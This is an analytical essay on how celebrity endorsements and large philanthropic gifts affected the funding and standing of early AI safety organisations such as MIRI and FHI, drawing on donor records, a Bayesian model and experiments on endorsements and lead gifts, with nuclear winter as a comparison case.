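# Whether celebrity endorsement and philanthropic money can shift the funding and public standing of AI safety work

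## AI safety work before 2014 and how to judge what changed it

AI safety work is research, policy work and advocacy meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, especially systems more capable than people. Much of it grew out of concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The field's founders worried most about superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks and might pursue goals its makers never intended.

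For its first decade or so, the field of AI safety was tiny, and a few rich people paid for most of it. From about 2014, physicists, entrepreneurs and later actors endorsed it publicly, and donors gave it far larger sums than before. AI was also improving fast over the same years, and people who already worked on AI safety were winning over colleagues without any celebrity's help, so the field's growth alone proves very little about the effect of the endorsements and donations. Any judgement of that effect has to start from where the field stood before 2014.

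### The first institutions and their donors

People worried about machines surpassing their makers long before any AI safety organisation existed. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, lists a 1961 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. Full-time jobs in the subject came much later. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in the United States in 2000 to develop "friendly" AI, whose goals would suit human beings. It moved to the San Francisco Bay Area later in the decade. Its best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality.

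*SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of the Singularity Institute's tax filings, attributes a steady rise in donations from 2006 onward to a few large contributors. In 2007, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, for a total of $323,000. The outsider had expected the money to come from many small gifts by enthusiasts, and admitted to having been very wrong.

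Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities for donors, interviewed the institute's staff about its finances. In his notes, Karnofsky (2011) put the institute's spending at around $500,000 a year and its income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000. Thiel had given $250,000 of that income, or between 36% and 50%. The share of a field's money that comes from its largest one or few donors is usually called donor concentration. The institute had four full-time employees, with salaries from $36,000 to $80,000, and housed some research fellows, who got room, board and at most $1,500 a month.

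In December 2012 the institute sold its name and annual conference, and the following month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists total contributions of $1,627,000 from Thiel's foundation and $1,631,447 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, though Tallinn's total includes matching funds and gifts made long after 2014. Both men also invested early in the AI company DeepMind.

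The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. Martin gave the university more than £70 million in total, then the largest gift in its history, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Very little of that went to FHI. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) puts the amount at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, plus £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 from the Oxford school Martin had endowed. The school supplied about 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016, and the insurer Amlin and private donors gave roughly 20% each. In its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

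Martin's gift was for field-building, meaning spending on a field's people and institutions rather than on a single result, and at first it funded hardly any AI safety work. FHI spent its early years largely on the ethics of human enhancement, for which it had a European Union grant. AI became a major focus only around 2010, after Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk and found that the chapter on AI was outgrowing the rest. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. The first of these hires came more than five years after the gift, through a change of focus that Martin can hardly have planned.

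FHI would probably not have existed without him, in Sandberg's view, because academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI had none of these. Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first hires and is not a neutral witness, but his reasoning is sound. He also quotes a complaint that, for lack of unrestricted private gifts, FHI had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work to satisfy them. Public funders therefore also steered research, as critics say private donors do.

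Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astrophysicist Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. Rees was a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. His involvement gave the field the support of an eminent scientist, though not an AI researcher, two years before the better-known endorsements began.

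These efforts were very small. Around 2010, Martin's early money, about £200,000 a year, and the Singularity Institute's spending together came to less than $1 million a year. A good part of that went to other work, such as enhancement ethics in Oxford and books on rationality in California.

### How researchers, officials and the public saw the subject

A field's standing, or how seriously people take it, has to be measured separately among researchers, officials and the public, because these groups can disagree completely.

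AI researchers generally thought powerful AI was possible. When Bostrom and his FHI colleague Vincent Müller surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2075. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, had convened a panel of leading researchers on long-term AI futures. On Pueyo's reading, the panelists more or less took eventual human-level AI for granted and were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, though some recommended more research on it. A summary of the panel's work urged AI researchers to lead on the ethics of AI "and not leave it to others!" This appeal looks like a mild instance of what sociologists call boundary work, in which established scientists try to mark a neighbouring group as outside proper science.

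AI safety work seems to have had low standing among AI researchers before 2014. Sandberg recalls scepticism among AI practitioners "that there was any real science to AI safety", and says FHI's researchers started publishing at AI conferences partly to answer it. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI risk. The next year he told the Singularity Institute that the people who ought to know better mostly ignored its arguments. This evidence is anecdotal. Sandberg was writing the history of his own institute, and Karnofsky said he knew little about AI research. Still, an insider looking back and an unconvinced outsider writing at the time give similar accounts, so it seems safe to conclude that the work's standing was low, though not exactly how low.

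The public had heard a lot about superintelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, was a largely hopeful book about machines overtaking people, and in 2006 he and Thiel helped the Singularity Institute start an annual Singularity Summit. By 2011 the summit drew more than 900 people to New York, and *TIME* had put the Singularity on its cover. That winter the institute's supporters were circulating an appeal titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011). Famous speakers and a magazine cover had not made it easy to raise $100,000, which was less than Thiel alone had given in 2007. Such publicity would not necessarily help fundraising, since much of the audience had presumably come to hear about the technology's promise rather than its dangers.

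There is less evidence of interest from government officials. An early example is from 2014, when Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord of FHI wrote a chapter on existential risk for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser.

### Gifts are not endorsements

An endorser is a well-known person who publicly supports a cause, whether or not they are expert in it. A lead donor makes a large, early and visible gift that may influence what others give. The same person can be both, but giving money to a cause does not always mean vouching for it.

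Thiel's case shows why it is risky to assume that a donor shares an organization's views. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes him as "a donor and enthusiastic endorser", and the institute's staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that he was one of their two biggest endorsers. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique from 2012, Karnofsky replied that he had seen no statement on the record from Thiel or Kurzweil agreeing with the institute's specific views. He had watched both men speak and suspected that they disagreed with it, and that they might be supporting the summit, or ambitious technology in general. A clear statement from either would have shifted his opinion somewhat. Thiel's money kept the institute going, but at least one careful outsider gave it almost no weight as evidence for the institute's views.

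### Estimating an effect

The thing to estimate is the counterfactual effect: the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the endorsement or gift. Take any measure of the field, such as its yearly income. Call its value B before the event and A some time afterwards, and let N be the value it would have reached by that later date with no event at all. The effect is A − N. What anyone can actually observe is A − B, and

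A − B = (A − N) + (N − B).

The last term is drift, the change that would have happened anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison sets drift to zero. But the field's subject was in the news more every year, so drift was very probably positive, and such comparisons will tend to overstate the effect of the celebrity or donor.

N has to be inferred, and the range of plausible values can be wide even in a simple case. Suppose that in 2007 Zahra and Cartmell would have given the same amounts without Thiel, and that nobody would have replaced him. Then his gift added $125,000 to the institute's income. If the other two gave because he had (crowding in, where one funder's money attracts other money), it added as much as $323,000. If other people held back because Thiel was already funding the institute (crowding out), it added less than $125,000. The tax filings are equally consistent with all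 three possibilities. Extra income also might not have changed the institute's work. In 2011 the institute told Karnofsky that it had no immediate plans for more funding, so another large gift then might have done little more than raise its bank balance.

Several other forces were helping the field grow at the same time, most obviously progress in AI itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) opens with the news that IBM's Watson had beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy*, Google's self-driving car had covered 700,000 miles without an accident by April 2014, and a DeepMind system had taught itself seven Atari games, three of them to a level above human experts. Google had bought DeepMind and eight other AI and robotics companies. Anyone who followed technology in 2014 had reasons to take AI seriously that were unrelated to the physicist Stephen Hawking or the entrepreneur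 Elon Musk. Such progress should raise interest in AI risk gradually and more or less everywhere. It explains less well why a particular institute would receive a specific sum within weeks of a specific statement, so those cases are worth examining for evidence of an endorser's influence.

Persuasion by experts is harder to separate out, because famous endorsers often repeat what experts have told them. Some of the people who mattered most were already discussing AI safety before any celebrity campaign. Bostrom circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller, at an Oxford conference in January 2011 where Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was among the speakers. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, gave the keynote at another FHI conference in September 2013. When a celebrity reads a philosopher's book and recommends it to millions, the two share the credit,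 and the endorsement is best judged by how much further the argument spread than it would have on its own.

Famous people may join causes that are already rising, in which case their endorsement results from the cause's success rather than contributing to it. This is a serious concern with late supporters, but much less of one with Thiel, who was giving by 2006, before the cause was popular. However, hardly anyone was paying attention then, so whatever his support signalled reached few people.

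Each case therefore needs the same questions:

1. What was the position before?
2. What exactly did the famous person say, or the donor give?
3. What changed, and when?
4. What else could explain the change?
5. What did it cost, in independence or reputation?

Timing matters in judging these effects, since a press statement can work within days, while Martin's gift took years. The drawbacks of support matter too, and they may stay hidden while relations are good. According to *SIAI—An Examination*, the Singularity Institute did not have enough in reserve to cover a year's spending. This gave its largest donor considerable power over it, whether or not he ever used it.

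Tallinn's support for the Singularity Institute is a small test case for these questions. In 2010 Karnofsky already thought the risks from AI were enormous, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. In February 2011 its staff told him that Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, had found none, and had become a donor. Karnofsky had not known of Tallinn's support and said that talking to him might change his mind. They talked later that year, but in 2012 Karnofsky still declined to recommend the institute, and his objections had grown stronger. He now thought its approach was more likely to raise the risk of catastrophe than to lower it, and he also counted against it the theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of its budget that year. However, he called reducing existential risk a promising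 area for philanthropy and put it on GiveWell's working agenda.

Tallinn probably had little to do with that last step. Karnofsky had said in 2010 that he meant to learn more about the subject, and GiveWell's readers kept asking him about it. Many of them belonged to the circles that became effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and which was an early source of AI safety funding. But Tallinn's name did get the institute a long hearing from Karnofsky, a sceptic who later led Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder after 2014. The hearing also led to a detailed public critique of the institute, though its own director conceded that many of the complaints were correct.

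## What experiments and theory say about famous endorsers and lead donors

Karnofsky gave the Singularity Institute a hearing because Tallinn supported it, but he did not recommend it. A famous supporter can draw attention to an organization without convincing people that its claims are right.

An endorsement could help a field in at least four ways. Most simply, it can draw attention, because people stop to read something when they recognise the person behind it. It can also signal quality, since someone who cannot judge the work may assume that the endorser has looked into it or asked somebody who has. It can make a view respectable, so that people who already partly held it feel safe saying so. Finally, famous people can get access to officials, who will often meet an actor or a billionaire more readily than a researcher with the same message.

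Most of the experimental evidence is about attention and perceived quality, which are much easier to measure than respectability and access. Researchers can count how many people share a message and ask people what they think of a charity. Respectability and access usually work through a few well-placed people over several years, and it is hard to randomly assign which politicians meet a celebrity.

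### An endorsement as evidence

Suppose a reader gives a research field a 20% chance of being sound, meaning that its central claims hold up and its work is worth paying for. Then a donor backs it. How much she should change her estimate depends on how often this donor backs sound fields and how often he backs unsound ones. Say he backs 60% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 such fields, 20 are sound and 80 are not, so he backs 12 sound fields and 16 unsound ones. Since 12 of the 28 fields he backs are sound, his support should raise her estimate from 20% to 43%.

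Now suppose the supporter is a celebrity who backs 60% of sound fields and 50% of unsound ones. She backs 12 sound fields and 40 unsound ones, so her support raises the reader's estimate only to 12 in 52, or 23%. She is as likely as the donor to support a sound field, but her support is weaker evidence because she also supports half of the unsound ones.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, written in odds. If the endorser backs a share *s* of sound fields and a share *u* of unsound ones, then

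new odds = old odds × (*s* / *u*).

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The donor's support multiplies those odds by 3, and the celebrity's support multiplies them by 1.2. About six such celebrities, each judging independently, would raise the field's credibility as much as one such donor.

A second donor with the same record as the first multiplies the odds by 3 again, but only if the two are independent, meaning that the first donor's choice has no influence on the second's among sound fields or among unsound ones. If the second donor always copies the first, his gift adds no information. If he copies half the time and decides for himself otherwise, his gift adds some information, but less than an independent donor's would.

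| Who backs the field | Sound fields (of 20) | Unsound fields (of 80) | Chance that the field is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| The celebrity | 12 | 40 | 23% |
| The donor | 12 | 16 | 43% |
| The donor and a pure copier | 12 | 16 | 43% |
| The donor and someone who copies half the time | 9.6 | 9.6 | 50% |
| The donor and a second, independent donor | 7.2 | 3.2 | 69% |

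Two donors may not be independent even if they have never met. If both decided to give after reading the same book, the second gift adds little evidence to the first. This matters for early AI safety work, whose donors and endorsers tended to learn about the subject from the same few people.

The arithmetic also explains why Karnofsky gave Thiel's money so little weight. If Thiel was backing ambitious technology in general, as Karnofsky suspected, he might well have given to the Singularity Institute whether or not its particular views were right, so his *s* and *u* would have been nearly equal. Similarly, Chiang and Knight found that readers respond to a newspaper's endorsement of a politician only when it differs from what they expected of that paper.

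How much an endorsement changes someone's mind also depends on where they start. The donor who raises one reader's estimate that a field is sound from 20% to 43% would raise another's from 1% to only 3%. Many AI researchers before 2014 were probably closer to the second reader, at least on the more dramatic claims. An endorsement can also count against a field. A reader who distrusts the endorser, and thinks he backs 20% of sound fields and 60% of unsound ones, should lower her estimate from 20% to 8% when he endorses a field.

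Celebrities can still be useful if their audience is large enough. The celebrity adds 3 percentage points and the donor adds 23, so she needs an audience more than seven times as large to produce the same total change in opinion. A famous actor's audience may be thousands of times larger than that of a foundation's grants page.

### Celebrities in experiments

Researchers have mostly tested celebrity endorsements in advertising. Forty-six experiments published by April 2016, with 10,357 participants in total, compared a celebrity endorsement with a non-celebrity endorsement or with none. Their pooled average effect was practically zero (0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.17).

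That average combines very different comparisons. Compared with having no endorser, a celebrity improved people's attitude to the product or cause by 0.24 standard deviations. The typical person who saw the celebrity liked it more than about 59% of the people who did not. Celebrities did 0.44 standard deviations worse than a quality seal or an award. On average, they had no reliable effect on awareness or on whether people intended to buy, give or volunteer.

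Celebrities did better when they had an obvious connection with what they endorsed, and when it was unfamiliar to the audience. They also did better when they appeared alongside it than when they explicitly recommended it. One explanation is that a recommendation prompts people to think of counterarguments. The best combination, a male actor who suits the product and does not explicitly recommend it, had a predicted effect of 0.90 standard deviations, but that figure is not very reliable because there were so many factors and only a few dozen studies. Still, it makes sense that people rely more on a celebrity when they know little else about the subject.

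Most of these experiments measured attitudes right after people saw an advertisement, so they show little about lasting effects or actual behaviour. A survey experiment by Malik and Thorvaldsdottir (2024), *Are Goodwill Ambassadors Good for Business?*, came closer to real fundraising. In January 2019 they recruited 1,200 Americans online, of whom 1,121 finished the survey. Participants read about the work of UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, on either girls' education or displaced children. In some versions the singer Shakira, a UNICEF ambassador since 2003, drew attention to the issue, and in the others a UNICEF expert did. Everyone then divided an imaginary $100 between themselves and UNICEF.

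Participants gave UNICEF just under $38 on average. Reading about Shakira changed this by about $1, which was not statistically significant, and did not make people more interested in learning about UNICEF. The researchers told half the participants that they would carry out one person's division with real money. This made people less generous, but it did not make Shakira any more effective. There was weak evidence that Hispanic participants gave about $10 more when they read about her, but this was significant only at the 10% level and in only one version of the analysis.

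The experiment suggests that once people are paying attention, a celebrity persuades them no better than an unknown expert does. Shakira may still be useful to UNICEF, because her main advantage is that people who would never read a UNICEF expert may listen to her. The experiment removed that advantage by requiring participants to read about the expert. Also, 1,060 of the 1,121 participants already knew UNICEF, so they had less need of anyone's recommendation.

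An endorser's connection to the cause may matter more than fame. Malik and Thorvaldsdottir cite an experiment by Wheeler in which the actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, did better than Harrison Ford at promoting a fictitious Parkinson's charity.

### Separating fame from reach

A celebrity's message may spread because millions of people see it, or because people treat it differently when they know who it came from. Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2023) separated these two effects in *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* In 2015 and 2016 they ran a vaccination campaign on Twitter in Indonesia with 37 celebrities and 9 organisations, who had over 11 million followers in total. They also recruited 1,032 ordinary users, mostly students. All of the participants let the researchers use their accounts to post messages that the health ministry had approved.

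The experiment randomised whether a celebrity posted a message as her own or passed on one from an ordinary user. At the time, Twitter showed only the names of a message's author and the last person to pass it on. When a celebrity's follower shared the message with his own followers, they therefore saw her name only if she had posted it as her own. Otherwise they saw the ordinary user's name and did not know she was involved. Both groups were at the same distance from the celebrity and saw the same kinds of message, but those who could see her name liked or shared the message 72% more.

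One weakness is that the celebrity's followers chose what to share, so the people their shares reached might have differed between the two cases. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test in which randomly chosen participants' accounts shared the messages automatically. The effect was, if anything, larger, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (*p* = 0.119).

A celebrity's direct followers always knew that she was involved, but they still liked or shared messages in her own name three times as often as messages she had passed on. Alatas and colleagues attribute 43% of the response to a celebrity's own message to her having written it, 24% to her involvement, and 33% to the message itself. This breakdown is rough because it combines the behaviour of direct followers with that of people one step further away.

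Citing a medical source made people 27% less likely to share a message. The researchers suggest this may be because people share things partly to show that they can recognise good information, and a source makes this too easy. Whatever the reason, a celebrity who credits the experts may reach fewer people than one who speaks as if the idea were her own. This is awkward for a scientific cause, because the experts are usually better evidence than the celebrity.

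The effects outside Twitter were much smaller. The researchers phoned 2,441 followers when only half the celebrities, chosen at random, had started posting. Seeing about 15 more campaign messages over a month made people 21% more likely to recognise the campaign's hashtag, but fewer than 8% recognised it to begin with, so the increase was between one and two people in every hundred. People also became slightly more likely to know that Indonesia makes its own vaccines, but were no better informed on three other points. They reported more vaccinations among neighbours, friends and relatives. The researchers found no effect on people's own decisions to vaccinate, though the survey was too small to rule out a substantial one. They call the survey evidence suggestive, which seems right.

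Two other studies suggest that celebrities draw attention rather than persuade. When students watched the actor Benedict Cumberbatch appeal on behalf of Syrian refugees, the images in the video made them more sympathetic, but his plea had no effect on their political views. *Star Power*, by Sanders, reports two field experiments on charitable giving in which a celebrity's immediate effect was either small or faded over time. The effect was more consistent among people already inclined to give. If AI safety is similar, a celebrity will mostly mobilise people who are already sympathetic.

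### Celebrities, charity income and votes

The only data on charities' actual income are observational. Erica Harris and Julie Ruth of Rutgers University analysed about 500 charities and found that those with celebrity supporters received 1.4% more in donations, or about $100,000 on average, according to KALW's *The Ice Bucket Challenge And Other Good Causes* (2014). These charities also spent 1.9% less on promotion and overheads. The gain in donations was only slightly larger, at 1.5%, for charities with the most famous celebrities.

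Charities and celebrities choose each other, so celebrities may not have caused all of this 1.4%. Harris told Rutgers that cultivating a relationship with a celebrity takes a charity a lot of time, and that doing so is a sign of good management. But well-managed charities might have raised more money even without a celebrity.

British researchers were more doubtful that celebrities matter. In two surveys of over 1,000 people each, Dan Brockington and a co-author showed respondents a list of seven well-known charities. Two-thirds could not connect a celebrity with any of them. Ruth replied that advertising can work on people who do not remember it. This is true, but it also means that the surveys and the income figures are both compatible with a small effect.

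The most impressive result comes from talk-show host Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama for president in May 2007, her first endorsement of a candidate. Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, compared American counties in the 2008 Democratic primary, using subscriptions to Winfrey's magazine to measure her influence in each. After adjusting for race, gender, income and other factors, they found that a 10% higher circulation went with a vote share for Obama about 0.34 percentage points higher. From this they estimate that Winfrey won him 1,015,559 votes.

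The magazine's readers may have been the kind of people who would have voted for Obama anyway. Garthwaite and Moore checked for this in several ways. Circulation did not predict Obama's results in the 2004 Illinois Senate primary, how liberally local members of Congress voted, or the Democratic share in earlier Senate elections. Using sales of Winfrey's book club selections instead of magazine subscriptions gave similar results. After the endorsement, donations to Obama increased more in counties where her magazine sold well. These checks make a real effect quite likely, but the estimated number of votes still depends on comparing counties that differ in many ways.

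Winfrey is also about the most favourable case available. When she picked Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* for her book club in 2004, its sales rose from about 12,000 copies in the three months before to 643,000 in the three months after. But KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, cites 2010 research in which endorsements by George Clooney and Angelina Jolie did not help political candidates.

### Why charities announce large gifts

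Charities often announce large early gifts, although standard economic theory implies that they shouldn't, because news of gifts already received crowds out further giving. In *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, Vesterlund (2002) suggests that charities do so because an announcement can help reveal how good the charity is.

The argument is that a rich donor has more reason than a small one to spend the time and money needed to find out whether a charity is any good. His word alone is not credible, because he wants others to give too and so wants them to think highly of the charity whatever he has found. He can convince them by giving more than he would have if everybody had already known the charity's quality. Richer donors have to give more to be convincing, because a moderate gift is such a small sacrifice for them.

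A lead gift discourages later donors by making their money less necessary, and encourages them by making the charity look better. A simple model shows when each effect is stronger. Suppose a second donor values the funding of a sound field logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same to her. She then wants the field's total funding to equal a fixed sum *K* multiplied by *p*, the probability she assigns to the field being sound. If *K* is $1 million, *p* is 20%, and there are no other donors, she gives $200,000.

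Now let the donor from the earlier example give $100,000 first, which raises her *p* to 43%. She wants the total to be about $429,000, so she gives $329,000. His gift has crowded in an extra $129,000. If the celebrity gives the same $100,000, *p* rises only to 23%, the desired total is $231,000, and the second donor gives $131,000. The celebrity's gift has crowded out $69,000. In general, a lead gift of size *L* crowds in money if

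*K* × (the rise in *p*) > *L*.

The limit is about $229,000 for the more discerning donor and about $31,000 for the celebrity. Above these limits, the second donor gives less than she would have given without the first donor.

This model leaves out the possibility that a larger gift may be more convincing. But it captures a real tension for lead donors, who need to give enough to show they are serious while leaving something for others to pay for. It also suggests that crowding in is difficult for an organisation with no immediate use for more money, like the Singularity Institute in 2011.

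There is some laboratory evidence that people treat lead gifts as information. *Why Announce Leadership Contributions?* describes an experiment in which only the first donor knew how valuable a shared project was. Later participants copied his contribution, as he expected. They might have done so to repay his generosity, but the researchers think this is unlikely.

### Naming the Gates Foundation

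The best field evidence on lead donors comes from TechnoServe, a charity that works on poverty in developing countries. It sent fundraising letters offering to match gifts with money from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. Some letters named the foundation and others mentioned only an anonymous donor, so the comparison tested the effect of the name. Karlan and List (2018), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, found that the letters naming the foundation raised more.

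Among people who had not given to TechnoServe before, the name increased income per letter by 51%, or 11.8 cents, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank that summarised an early version of the research. This implies a rise from about 23 cents to about 35. The chance that a person gave anything rose by 26%. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty, reports a separate comparison with letters that offered no match, in which the matching offer raised the response rate by 80%. But the starting rate was 0.5%, so more than 99% of people still gave nothing, and those who gave did not give larger amounts.

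Karlan and List think that people took the foundation's support as a sign of quality. The effect was strongest among people who had previously given to other poverty charities that received Gates money, and who had perhaps come to trust the foundation's choices. In an earlier version of the paper, Karlan and List (2014) also report that the effect lasted after the matching period ended, so the match was not the only reason people gave. Still, some people may have given because they liked being associated with Bill Gates, not because they had learned anything about TechnoServe.

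The form of the gift may also matter. Existing theory predicted that a promise to match other people's gifts would raise more than seed money, which the donor gives at the start, but recent experiments found the opposite. *Informative fundraising* (Krasteva and Saboury, 2018) tries to explain this with a model in which donors are unsure how good the charity is. In the model, both the charity's choice between a match and seed money and the lead donor's decision to contribute can reveal something about the charity's quality. Two gifts of the same size might therefore have quite different effects on later donors.

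### From charities to a research field

None of these field or survey experiments was about AI risk, and none tested scientists or officials. How well the results apply to AI safety depends on whose opinion is in question.

These findings probably carry over best to the general public. Most people in 2014 knew far less about AI safety than about UNICEF, and celebrities have more influence when their audience knows little. But warning about AI is an explicit kind of endorsement, which worked less well in advertising. The response it calls for is also more complicated than a donation. A person can accept that AI is dangerous without concluding that any particular group deserves money for working on it, and the most visible groups may not be the best ones.

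AI researchers judge work by measures such as peer review, conference acceptances and colleagues' opinions, which resemble the quality seals and awards that outperformed celebrities in advertising. An actor's endorsement would therefore probably do little for AI safety's standing among researchers, and might harm it if they took the endorsement as a sign that the field cannot win support on its merits. A respected computer scientist should have much more influence. A donor who funds research that other scientists can assess might also have more influence, though this effect would take years to appear.

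A celebrity endorsement may influence officials even if it changes no one's mind, as long as they think the public is listening. In a Pew Research Center poll cited by Garthwaite and Moore, 69% of respondents said that Winfrey's endorsement would not affect their own vote, but 60% thought that it would help Obama. A politician who shares this belief about other people has a reason to take a celebrity's cause seriously. The same belief might make a cause more respectable, because people can feel safer expressing a view when they think others have become more open to it. But endorsements can also alienate people. In a field experiment by Arceneaux and Kolodny, telling Republican voters that a liberal group had endorsed two Democratic candidates reduced those candidates' Republican support. This is a risk for AI safety groups that want both parties to support their legislation.

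The charity experiments are least helpful on funding. Large charities collect small sums from many people, so an average effect of 1.4% matters to them. For the Singularity Institute in 2011, 1.4% of a year's income would have been $10,000 at most, a small fraction of what Thiel alone gave. In a field like this, a celebrity's effect on the average person matters much less than whether she reaches one of the few people who can fund a whole institute. An experiment with 1,121 participants could find no average effect even if the same endorsement would persuade one billionaire in a hundred. So the small effects in these experiments do not show that endorsements made little difference to AI safety funding. They suggest looking for any difference in particular donors' decisions rather than in the number of people who heard the message.

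The quality signal is also harder to interpret in AI safety than in most other fields. Winfrey's audience could judge her taste by the books she had already recommended, and Gates donors could look at the foundation's other charities. Nobody had a record of being right about the dangers of superintelligence, because no superintelligent system existed. People had to guess how much weight to give a physicist's or an entrepreneur's support from how sensible that person had been about other things.

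## Nuclear winter, asteroid detection and molecular nanotechnology

Before AI safety, supporters of other causes also asked for money and attention because of something nobody had seen. In 1983 the astronomer and television presenter Carl Sagan told Americans that smoke from a nuclear war could freeze the survivors. Two former astronauts later tried to raise $450 million from private donors for a telescope to find dangerous asteroids. Eric Drexler spent decades promoting tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, but most of the money for nanotechnology went to other people. All three causes had famous advocates or a lot of publicity, and they are old enough for us to assess the results.

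### Nuclear winter

Until the early 1980s, studies of nuclear war concentrated on blast, radioactive fallout and damage to the ozone layer. In June 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks argued in the Swedish environmental journal *Ambio* that smoke from burning cities and forests might darken much of the northern hemisphere for weeks. Five scientists, Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, turned this idea into a computer model in a study known as TTAPS, after their initials. For a given choice of targets, the model calculated the fires, the smoke, the sunlight the smoke would absorb and the resulting temperature on the ground. In one scenario a war of only 100 megatons cooled the Earth's surface by 20 to 40°C, possibly for months.

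Richard Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter", but Carl Sagan was the more famous scientist. He described the theory on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a Sunday supplement that went to more than 10 million Americans, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. A two-day conference in Washington followed immediately. The scientific paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December, almost eight weeks after the magazine article.

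*The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a scathing blog article by an opponent, gives the most detailed account of who paid for the campaign. According to the article, the president of the Audubon Society, a conservation group, sent the *Ambio* issue to Robert Scrivner of the Rockefeller Family Fund. Scrivner brought together foundations and scientific groups that favoured disarmament. They eventually recruited two dozen foundations and more than 100 scientists, and a public relations firm commissioned a painting of nuclear winter. These details deserve some caution, given the source. If they are right, the foundations seem to have paid mainly for organising and publicity, since the study's researchers already had jobs, three of them at NASA's Ames Research Center.

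The government took an interest in nuclear winter before the public did. *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, dates the first federal research money to fiscal year 1983, which ended a month before the *Parade* article. Early in 1983 the Pentagon also asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the theory and paid for the work. Sagan's campaign therefore cannot have started the government's interest, although the earlier *Ambio* paper or word of the TTAPS work may have.

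The campaign could still have increased the amount of funding. Federal spending on nuclear winter research was about $3.5 million in fiscal year 1985 and $5.5 million in 1986, under a plan that the president's science adviser had requested. Congress held hearings and required the administration to report on the subject. GAO credited TTAPS with focusing attention on the problem and adding support for research, but that credit covers both the paper and the publicity. Some scientists thought the money was too little to get answers soon enough.

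None of this changed defence policy. A March 1985 headline in *Nature* summarised the official position as "Pentagon says yes, it may happen, but 'so what?'" The administration thought it premature to act on such an uncertain theory, and the White House science office complained that GAO gave the theory too much credit just by discussing what it might imply.

Other scientists had meanwhile found serious weaknesses in the model. It averaged conditions over the whole globe and the whole year. It treated the planet as either all land or all ocean, so it left out the heat that oceans would carry to the cooling continents. It also left out the thunderstorm-like clouds that large fires can create, which might rain out some of the smoke before it spread. TTAPS acknowledged these problems and asked for more research. In December 1984 the National Academy of Sciences judged the theory plausible, but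 its scientists would not endorse any particular number.

Later modelling lowered the estimates. A model that included global air circulation gave a cooling of 10 to 20°C instead of 35°C, according to Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt*, a summary of a book about scientists who cast doubt on others' research. This "nuclear autumn" would still cause crops to fail. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had set out the policy implications two and a half years earlier. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a field that is still divided, even after a new National Academies report that Congress had authorised in 2021.

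### What the publicity cost

Sagan's critics objected to the publicity before publication as well as to the physics. In a master's thesis on the episode, Powell argues that Sagan's team put "hype and media publicity" ahead of the normal channels of scientific review. This seems a little harsh, because the physicist Hans Bethe had sent the team a memo on its work by the beginning of August 1983, and the publicity preceded the journal paper by only eight weeks. Most of the same objections to the model would have followed even if the paper had come out first.

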